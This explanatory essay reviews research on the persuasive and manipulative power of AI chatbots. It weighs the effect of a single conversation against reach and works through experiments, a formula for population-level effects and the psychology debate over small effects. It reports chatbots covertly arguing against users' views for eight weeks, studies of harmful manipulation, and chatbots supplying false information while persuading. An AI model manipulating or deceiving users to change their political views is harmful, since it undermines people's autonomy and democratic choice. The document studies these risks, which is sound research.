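# Effect per conversation or cheap scale: how to measure the risk of AI manipulation

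## The two measures and the dispute between them

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. Researchers usually have people talk to a chatbot once and measure how much their views change. The effect per conversation is the average change compared with people who had no such conversation. Assessing the risk to an election also requires a second measure, which is how much opinion changes across a whole population. This depends on how many people use the chatbot as well as how persuasive it is, so a weakly persuasive chatbot with a hundred million users could change opinion more than one that sways nearly everyone who discusses politics with it but has few such conversations.

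*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate both. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, a chatbot argued for a political position, such as making undocumented immigrants eligible for in-state tuition at American state colleges. Other participants watched a video of a person making the case or, in the second experiment, a real campaign advertisement. Chatbot and video moved opinion by about the same amount. The team then tried to recruit people into conversations and estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter the chatbot persuaded, compared with about $100 for video advertising. But few people who saw the invitation accepted it, and the team judged the older methods much easier to scale.

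Both camps can use this result. One can argue that a chatbot already does the work of a professional campaign for less money, and Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. The other can reply that a cheap persuader is of limited use to a campaign that cannot find it an audience. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, takes the second view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He cites the cost estimate and grants that persuasion is now "dirt cheap" in theory, but argues that the hard part is getting anyone's attention. The price comparison is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a video ad keeps only 1% of its survey effect in the real world while the chatbot keeps all of its own. The median expert they polled had guessed 14% for the ad, and at that rate the ad would cost about $7 per voter.

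### How an experiment measures persuasion

The effect per conversation comes from a randomised experiment. Researchers recruit people, usually from a paid online panel, and randomly assign them to talk to the persuasive chatbot or join a comparison group. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the comparison group watched a video unrelated to immigration. Afterwards everyone answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, party and everything else, so a gap in their answers larger than chance would produce is caused by the conversation. The size of that gap is the effect size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study, defines its effect as the difference in average opinion between the two groups after the conversation.

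A quicker method is to ask people how persuasive a message seems, but Chen and colleagues warn that such ratings rarely track how much the message changes anyone's mind. Another is to have software look for persuasive arguments in a chatbot's replies. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), objects that how well an argument works depends on who is reading it and what that person already thought. The comparison group also affects the result, so a study that compares a chatbot with no message will report a larger effect than one that compares the same chatbot with a good advertisement.

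Effect sizes come in three units, which are easy to confuse. Suppose five people in a comparison group rate a policy at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, an average of 50, on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely for). Five similar people talk to a chatbot first and answer 24, 44, 54, 64 and 84, an average of 54. The effect is 4 scale points. If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, the comparison group has 40% support and the chatbot group has 60%, so the same conversation has an effect of 20 percentage points. The third unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. It is 20 points in both groups, so the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers like this unit because it lets them compare studies that used different scales.

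The percentage-point figure is the least stable of the three because it depends on how many people start close to the line. If the person at 50 had started at 45, the same nudge would have moved nobody across it, and the effect would have been zero percentage points.

The units in published results are easy to confuse. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' first experiment moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, averaged over three questions, and raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. In a later experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026), a member of the same team, found that one openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The figures 0.363 and 0.36 are in different units, although they look like the same result. Some papers,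 including *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, also write "percentage points" for movements on a 0 to 100 rating scale. Those are scale points, so they don't measure the share of people who changed sides.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in Simon's sense, changes minds through reasons a person can inspect and reject, while manipulation works through deception or by exploiting a weakness. But Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "persuasion" for both. They divide it into rational persuasion, which appeals openly to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. They treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. They also write that people who change their minds for good reasons understand why and stand by the change, while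 people who discover they were manipulated feel "played".

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) uses a still broader sense of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and outright deceit. A forecast about persuasion in Linch's sense covers much that Simon's sense leaves out.

Most experiments measure persuasion. Researchers instruct a model to win someone over on a policy question and record how far the person's answers move. This measure doesn't distinguish sound arguments from tricks, and Jones and Bergen expect a model with such instructions to use some of each. They doubt that there is a clear line between the two, since a speaker can mislead by choosing true facts selectively. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*,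 points out that a substantial portion of the information chatbots gave in two of the largest studies was false.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is one of the few studies to test for manipulation directly. It covers finance, public policy and health, and leaves companionship, romance and mental health to later work. A small effect from open argument about tuition fees is therefore weak evidence about what a trusted companion could do by deceit. A large effect would not be evidence of manipulation either, because open argument is not deceptive.

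### Who expects a large risk, and who does not

On one view, small effects become a large risk when contact is cheap and reaches enormous numbers of people. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, a policy article from the University of Bath, suggest that the main danger may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, even if each message has only a modest effect. Lukasz Olejnik makes a similar argument in King's College London's *Weaponising AI*, saying that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift voters more than a professional campaign video does, at low cost, in any language and around the clock. Bocconi University, summarising a 2025 study of single AI-written messages, reports that larger models were barely more persuasive than small ones, but adds that a "5-point swing, applied across millions of voters, can decide elections." That inference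 is too hasty, because the messages were about policies such as immigration and health care, participants read them only as part of the study, and changing someone's opinion on a policy does not necessarily change their vote.

Another part of the same position concerns depth of contact more than breadth. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see a new kind of risk in chatbots' ability to answer back and sustain long exchanges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says influence may grow as users become emotionally attached to AI systems and rely on them for advice, though it finds limited evidence on the size of these effects. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their experiments, which used single conversations of about five chatbot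 messages, could not test this.

The opposing position is that forecasts should come down because results outside the laboratory have been weak. The best evidence for it is Kalla's experiment, in which a chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that this was its aim. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about 1 percentage point. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The economist-blogger bases the same argument on public events.

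In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats. This evidence is suggestive at best, because AI-generated advertisements are not conversations and many things besides advertising affect an election. Simon and Sacha Altay had already argued in *Don't Panic Yet* that commentators overestimated generative AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Linch, who takes AI persuasion seriously as a future danger, also thinks that current systems persuade people better than professionals do in the laboratory, but probably not outside it.

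The two camps sometimes cite the same documents. AI developers publish reports on propagandists who use their products, and Hinds and colleagues cite such reports as proof that real influence operations already use AI. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's reports for the opposite purpose, noting that none of the five operations in the first one scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches real audiences. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists further cases, from false identities to extremist recruitment, but concedes that such examples do not show how well the influence works.

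The estimates have not all moved in the same direction, and those from laboratory studies have risen. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models outperform campaign advertisements, which earlier models had only matched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is also more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. Simon and Tadepalli accept these results, but they argue for lower forecasts because paid participants differ from ordinary people, who have other things to do.

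### From one conversation to a population

John Zaller's 1992 model of public opinion gives political scientists a way to describe that distance. In the model, persuasion takes two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, and only then can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues built their study on this model because most earlier work had measured only acceptance. Survey experiments use forced exposure, meaning that researchers assign people to the conversation and usually pay them for it, so the first step is almost guaranteed.

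Outside the survey, the first step, exposure, may account for most of the outcome. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. This supports the first camp if chatbots gain a mass audience for political argument, and the second camp if they do not.

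A simple product puts the pieces together:

total change = people offered contact × engagement rate × effect per conversation × share that persists, adjusted for repetition and opposing messages

In symbols, T = N × g × d × p × a × (1 − c), where:

- N is the number of people to whom someone offers a conversation.
- g is the engagement rate, the share of those people who take part. N × g is the reach.
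- d is the effect per conversation among the people who take part.
- p is persistence, the share of the effect that remains on the date that matters, such as polling day.
- a adjusts for repetition. It equals 1 if further conversations add nothing to the first, and rises above 1 if their effects accumulate.
- c adjusts for opposing messages. It is the share of the change that arguments from the other side undo.

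If d is in percentage points, written as a fraction, T is the net number of people who changed sides. If d is in scale points or standard deviations, converting T to a number of people requires knowing how many started near the point where they would change sides.

Olejnik, like Hinds and colleagues, stresses N and the low cost of raising it. Simon and Tadepalli stress g. Writers who worry about attachment and long relationships expect a, and perhaps d, to grow. Few people on either side say much about c, although Jones and Bergen say AI-written arguments for opposing positions may cancel out, and Olejnik expects everyone who fights an election to use the technology soon.

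One weakness of the product is that its factors depend on one another. People who accept an invitation to argue with a chatbot may be easier or harder to move than people whom a researcher pays to do it, so a d measured in a survey may not hold at the g of ordinary life. Kalla's experiment shows how much the effect can change. When a chatbot slips its arguments into everyday use, nobody has to agree to a political conversation, which removes much of the difficulty with g. But eight weeks of this moved people about a tenth as far as one open conversation did.

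## How far one conversation moves people, and how the estimates changed

The best estimates of d, the effect per conversation, come from studies in which tens of thousands of people in total each had a single, openly persuasive conversation like the one in Kalla's experiment. Tailoring arguments to a person's profile adds much less to the effect than small early studies suggested. Chatbots at first seemed about as persuasive as people, but they now outperform trained human persuaders.

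The three largest of these experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. AISI ran them with Oxford and other universities, and they produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom held more than one conversation. Some accounts, including AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, give the number of responses as the number of participants. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to take. Participants could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

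A conversation moved opinion by 9.4 scale points in the average version of the experiment, and by 15.2 among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people about 7 points, while talking to it moved them about 10. The gap was slightly wider for GPT-4.5, a later model.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British team had a larger sample than earlier studies that found no advantage for conversation, but nine minutes of conversation contain far more text than a 200-word message. The extra effect may therefore come from the additional arguments rather than from the chance to answer back.

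### Policies and candidates

Opinions about well-known politicians move less than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments on national elections in three countries. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They then placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

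These figures are not directly comparable with the British 9.4. Everyone in the election experiments talked to a persuasive chatbot, so the gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.

People also changed how they said they would vote. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding gap was 8.4 points for Carney in Canada and 9.5 points for Trzaskowski in Poland.

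Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, a chatbot arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no" left the two groups 22.7 scale points apart. That is nearly eight times the gap in the presidential experiment, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be between 17 and 28. A likely reason is that American voters already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris but not much about psychedelics law.

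The journal's referees saw an early version with only the American results and were unsure what to make of the small shift. In the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the same paper under its earlier title, one referee doubted that 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter in a national election full of competing messages. Another pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and asked how many people had switched sides. The figures for stated votes partly answer that question, but nobody checked how participants later voted.

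### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Many people feared early on that chatbots would become steadily more persuasive as they grew, giving whoever had the most computing power a lasting advantage in shaping opinion. The British team tested this with 17 models, the largest of which was trained with more than ten thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. A tenfold increase in computing power went with an extra 1.6 scale points of persuasion. On that trend, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive.

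Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that, though they are probably the same size. The March 2025 version moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, probably because of post-training, the later stage of development in which a company shapes how a model behaves. So persuasiveness can jump between two releases of the same product, and a forecast based on computing power alone would not predict this.

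In its own post-training, the British team also trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 scale points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with modest resources could build strong persuaders. However, their own method took more than modest resources, because the predicting model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of paid conversations. The technique added only about 0.6 points to models that large companies had already post-trained.

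The effect also depended on the models' instructions. It was 10.6 scale points when the team told models to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when it simply told them to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from research on human campaigners did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic exchange in which people talk about their experiences. When Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts, the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

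The British team estimated an effect of 15.9 scale points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and 26.5 among people who started out opposed. These are large effects for one conversation, and they suggest that the average of 9.4 understates what a determined and skilled user of these systems could do in the same setting.

### Why the effect of personalisation shrank

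Another early fear was microtargeting, in which a campaign uses personal data to fit its message to each voter. Small studies seemed to justify this fear. Matz and colleagues (2024) reported that messages written by ChatGPT worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and found that GPT-4 did particularly well when it had personal details about its opponent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists only 300 people in each comparison from the debate study.

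A sample of that size can easily exaggerate an effect. Suppose that people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 scale points and that personalisation truly adds 1 point. Researchers compare 150 people who got a personalised message with 150 who got a generic one. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone, is 20 × √(2/150), or about 2.3 points. By convention, a statistically significant gap must be about twice the standard error, or 4.5 points here. The experiment can therefore find a significant benefit only when chance has inflated the effect to more than four times its true size. With 10,000 people in each group, the threshold drops to about 0.55 points, so the researchers can detect the 1-point effect without chance inflating it.

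Publication makes this worse if journals prefer significant results, because the lucky experiments are published and the others are not. Hölbling and colleagues tested for this bias in the research comparing AI with human persuaders. They found that small studies gave systematically different results from large ones, which is a warning sign. A second test detected no missing studies. They had only 12 results, so neither test is decisive.

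Studies that rely on ratings of how persuasive a message seems can also mislead. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* cautions that people can think better of a message without changing their attitude. Hölbling and colleagues add that such ratings may overstate success, partly because participants give the answer that looks good. One of the seven studies in their analysis, on vaccination messages, had only these ratings.

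Studies with larger samples found that personalisation added very little. The British team tried three ways of using personal information, including training models on people's age, gender, politics and stated reasons for their views. The three methods added 0.43 scale points on average, and none added as much as 1. Argyle and colleagues also found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. In Poland, Lin and colleagues removed the personalisation from some conversations and saw the effect fall by 1.6 points, but the margin of error included both no loss and a loss of 6 points.

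These results measure what a profile adds to a conversation. A chatbot without one still learns what a person thinks from what they type and can adjust its arguments, which may be why the profile adds so little. The profiles also held only an opinion, the reasons for it and a few demographic facts, much less than a chatbot could learn from someone who has confided in it for a year.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

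Until recently, studies usually found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang found this in a 2023 meta-analysis, which pooled results from 121 experiments with nearly 54,000 people in total. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI matched humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but was worse at changing intentions.

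Hölbling and colleagues analysed only large language models and found much the same. Across seven studies with 17,422 people, the average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, indistinguishable from zero. However, the results varied more than chance would explain, and most came from conditions that were already becoming outdated. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, models several generations behind the best of 2025. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to live conversation with newer models, although it fairly summarised the research up to May 2025.

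The first sign that chatbots had become more persuasive came from Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which began with an experiment on 12,988 Americans in August 2025. Four chatbots argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition, and raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. (The paper labels these figures "scale points", but they are changes in the share of supporters.) The video had nearly the same effect in the team's 2025 study on the same policy, but the older chatbot tested there only roughly matched it, raising support by about 13 percentage points.

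The benchmark's other comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault stopped the human video from playing. The researchers instead took an estimate from their earlier study and adjusted it to the new sample, which gave 5.9 percentage points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In November 2025 they tested newer models on another 6,157 people, with no human comparison. Direct evidence that AI beats campaign advertising therefore comes from only one issue. The benchmark also compares a video of a minute or less with a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, and real campaigns show their advertisements many times.

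Chen and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of the British results. They gave their chatbots the same instruction to argue from information and found no overall benefit in the first experiment. With GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Newer models may already use plenty of facts without being told to, which would explain why the instruction no longer helps, but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

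The tests reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a harder comparison than a short video. Members of the British team had people discuss a policy by text with either an AI or a human, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved people about 13 scale points, more than any group of humans did.

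| Human persuaders | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none had a larger effect than the AI. They then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but they improved by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

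Slowing the AI down worked much better. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds.

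So the AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. This is a real advantage that training can't give a human typist, but it depends on people continuing to read. Six replies of 294 words add up to nearly 1,800 words of political argument, and people who can close the window may not read that much, even if paid participants do. The rules of the experiment also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

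### From opinions to actions

A person whose attitude moves 10 points on a scale may still not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether people acted after the conversation. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had an AI ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked the button. People who had the persuasive conversation were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

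Opinions moved much less. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

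Those two correlations are weak evidence on their own. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to correlate. The results for factual argument are more convincing. In the first experiment, an instruction to use facts about the issue moved opinion nearly three times as far as other instructions did, but it won no more signatures. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign.

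Hackenburg and colleagues offer an explanation familiar to political scientists. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures rose mostly among those who did. Someone who already agrees cannot move much further on an opinion scale but may still need a push to act. An experiment that measures only opinions detects almost no effect on that person, so it can understate what a campaign would gain from mobilising its supporters.

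The result was similar for donations. In the final experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans*, an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, a kind of information that had worked better than general facts in the petition experiments.

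Afterwards, both donors and non-donors rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. They also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers suspect that people who feel convinced rate everything highly, so these ratings don't help much in identifying which technique worked.

Signing a petition takes only a minute, and the donation came out of a pound that the researchers had just given participants. Neither result is much evidence of whether a chatbot could change a vote or persuade someone to give up a month's wages.

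### Paid attention, one topic and one sitting

All these experiments relied on forced exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues call the result "captive attention" and warn that it may be hard to obtain outside a survey. A referee of the *Nature* study added that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most voters. Participants in that study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out. This warning might put people on guard and reduce the effect, so the artificial setting does not necessarily inflate every estimate.

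The researchers also chose the topics, often considering whether opinion could move. For part of the British study, they picked issues with moderate public support so that people could shift in either direction. The debaters voted for the issues they expected to argue best. Each conversation stayed on one subject, whereas in ordinary life a political question may come up only briefly among unrelated tasks.

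Finally, the main figures all come from a single sitting. The persuader was a stranger with no history of giving the person good advice, which probably made the effect smaller. But people gave their answers within minutes of the last message, before anyone on the other side could reply, which probably made it larger.

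## How small effects add up across many people

In an electorate of 100 million, an effect of 5 percentage points would lead 5 million people to change sides, enough to overturn a lead of nearly 10 million votes. Bocconi University's warning about a 5-point swing relies on this calculation, which assumes that every voter sees the message, that nobody changes back before polling day and that the other side doesn't campaign in response.

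### A worked example

The formula T = N × g × d × p × a × (1 − c) replaces those assumptions with numbers. Suppose a campaign offers a conversation to all 100 million voters and 1% accept. One million people talk to the chatbot, and 5% of them, or 50,000, come over to the campaign's side. By polling day four in five of those have drifted back, which leaves 10,000. Opposing arguments win back half of the rest, and repetition adds nothing. The total is 5,000 people:

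100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 5,000

That is a thousandth of the first figure, even though the effect per conversation is the same. All these numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows roughly how much each factor matters.

| Factor changed | From | To | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5,000 |
| Effect per conversation (d) | 5 points | 15 points | 15,000 |
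| Persistence (p) | 20% | 100% | 25,000 |
| Repetition (a) | 1 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Opposing messages (c) | 50% | 0% | 10,000 |
| Engagement rate (g) | 1% | 50% | 250,000 |

Doubling any of the multipliers doubles the total, but some can realistically grow more than others. Persistence cannot exceed 100%, so here it can raise the total at most fivefold. Silencing the opposition only doubles the total. Tripling the effect per conversation is already a generous assumption. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI was the best persuader, and it moved people a little under three times as far as ordinary survey participants did. Repetition has no obvious ceiling, but it only helps if later conversations keep adding to the effect of the first.

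The engagement rate can be almost anything. At 50% the campaign wins over 250,000 people, and at 0.01% it wins over 50.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that online messages differ far more in audience size than in persuasive power.

Suppose a post reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of 2% of them, or 200 people. A post three times as persuasive would change 600 minds in the same audience, while the original post would change 20,000 if it reached a hundred times as many people at the same 2% rate.

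In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages that 24 language models of very different sizes wrote on ten American political issues. According to Bocconi's account of the results, a model ten times larger than the leading ones might be less than one point more persuasive. Reaching ten times as many people, by contrast, would multiply the number persuaded by ten if nothing else changed.

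If reach matters most, the risk could be large even when the effect per conversation is modest. But anyone who forecasts a large influence then has to show where the willing audience will come from, a problem that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* calls a "critical bottleneck". Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, but most requests to a chatbot may have nothing to do with politics, and getting people into a political conversation costs money.

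Messages that reach more people may also be less persuasive. In *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, Tucker (2012) randomly showed people either an online video advertisement or an unrelated one, then asked about their intention to buy the product. The advertisements with the most views raised that intention less. Product videos differ greatly from political conversations, but a similar trade-off is plausible for chatbots, because the long, fact-heavy exchanges that persuade best in experiments are probably the hardest to get people to finish. Multiplying the effect of a 14-minute conversation by the audience for a ten-second one would therefore greatly overestimate the total. Still, a message that is half as persuasive but reaches a hundred times as many people has fifty times the impact, so Tucker's result weakens Tappin's argument but does not overturn it.

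Uncertainty about reach also makes it hard to infer a message's persuasive power from its results, because the estimate depends on how many people are assumed to have been able to see it. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric, uses Twitter and donation data to estimate a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who act because of a message, out of those who received it and would not otherwise have acted. The estimate is 0.94% if everyone in the potential audience could have seen the rhetoric, but about 9.45% if only a tenth of them could.

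### Psychologists' argument about small effects

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute for decades. Researchers often judge a cause by the share of variance it explains, meaning how much of the variation in an outcome goes with variation in that cause. In the classic example, from *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of a baseball batter's success in a single attempt depends on skill.

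Major-league batters succeed in about 27% of attempts, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. The variance from skill is therefore 0.025², or 0.000625, while the total variance in the outcome of a single attempt is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. Skill explains about 0.000625 / 0.197 of the total, or roughly a third of 1%. Abelson asked staff and students in Yale's psychology department to guess the figure, and their median answer was 25%.

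Their intuition was sensible, because people judge batters over a season. Over hundreds of attempts, good and bad luck largely cancel out, while skill affects every attempt. Abelson's figures imply that skill explains about 64% of the variance in season averages for players with 550 attempts. Abelson suggested that the effects of advertising might build up in a similar way, provided that researchers are confident the effect is above zero and there is substantial scope for it to accumulate.

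The baseball comparison covers both adding up effects across people and adding them up within one person. Changes in different people's votes can be summed, much as a team sums its players' hits. Whether a tenth conversation moves the same person further than the first did is a separate psychological question. A persuaded voter can also change back, so the effect may not last the way a recorded hit does.

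Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, took up Abelson's argument. They measure effects with a correlation, r, and call an r of 0.05 very small for a single event but potentially consequential in the fairly short run. In one example, a political consultant chooses between two television advertisements whose effectiveness differs by that amount, and 30 million people will see the one chosen. If half of viewers are persuaded overall, an r of 0.05 corresponds to success rates of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the better advertisement would persuade 1.5 million more people than the other.

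The choice matters, but the example assumes a large audience. The consultant is already buying airtime that will reach 30 million people, while a chatbot that argues about politics has no guaranteed audience. The effect in Kalla's eight-week experiment, equivalent to an r of about 0.017, was also smaller than the one in this example.

Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, argued that small effects are the normal building blocks of psychology and can become important over time and at scale. They compared psychological traits with genetic ones, to which many genes each contribute a little.

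Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) replied in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that such claims need evidence, or at least reasoning that someone could prove wrong. For example, Götz and colleagues had cited research on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a measure of unconscious bias, as a case where small effects accumulate. Primbs and colleagues pointed out that the IAT researchers had neither demonstrated the accumulation nor specified how it would happen.

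Primbs and colleagues also questioned a popular medical example. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack is only about 0.03, yet aspirin saves lives. They compare aspirin to a bulletproof vest, which has almost no effect on the chance of dying across the whole population, because hardly anyone gets shot, but a large effect for those who do. Aspirin's average effect is small for the same reason, since most people in the sample were never going to have a heart attack. In a typical psychology experiment, nearly everyone could respond to the treatment, so a small average effect may mean the treatment is weak.

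This distinction is useful for AI persuasion. If an effect is small across a whole electorate because few voters talked to the chatbot, the chatbot may still strongly influence the people who use it, and its total effect could grow with its audience. But if the effect is small in an experiment where everyone had the conversation, a large total effect would require an enormous number of conversations.

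Anvari, Kievit and colleagues offer the most practical response to the dispute in *Not all effects are indispensable*. They found that 31 of 48 citations of Götz and colleagues' article used it to justify the importance of some effect, while none considered any argument against that effect's importance. They ask researchers to state both what could amplify an effect outside the laboratory and what could counteract it. People may get used to a message, resist it or return to a settled view. Effects can also grow by spreading from person to person. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote also affected the voting of their close friends. The product formula leaves out this spread, so it could understate the influence of a chatbot whose users repeat its arguments to others.

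Anvari and colleagues put the same burden on people who dismiss small effects. A sceptic who says that AI persuasion will be lost among the other influences on an election has to identify the forces that will counteract it and explain why they will be stronger than the forces that amplify it.

### Opponents who use the same tool

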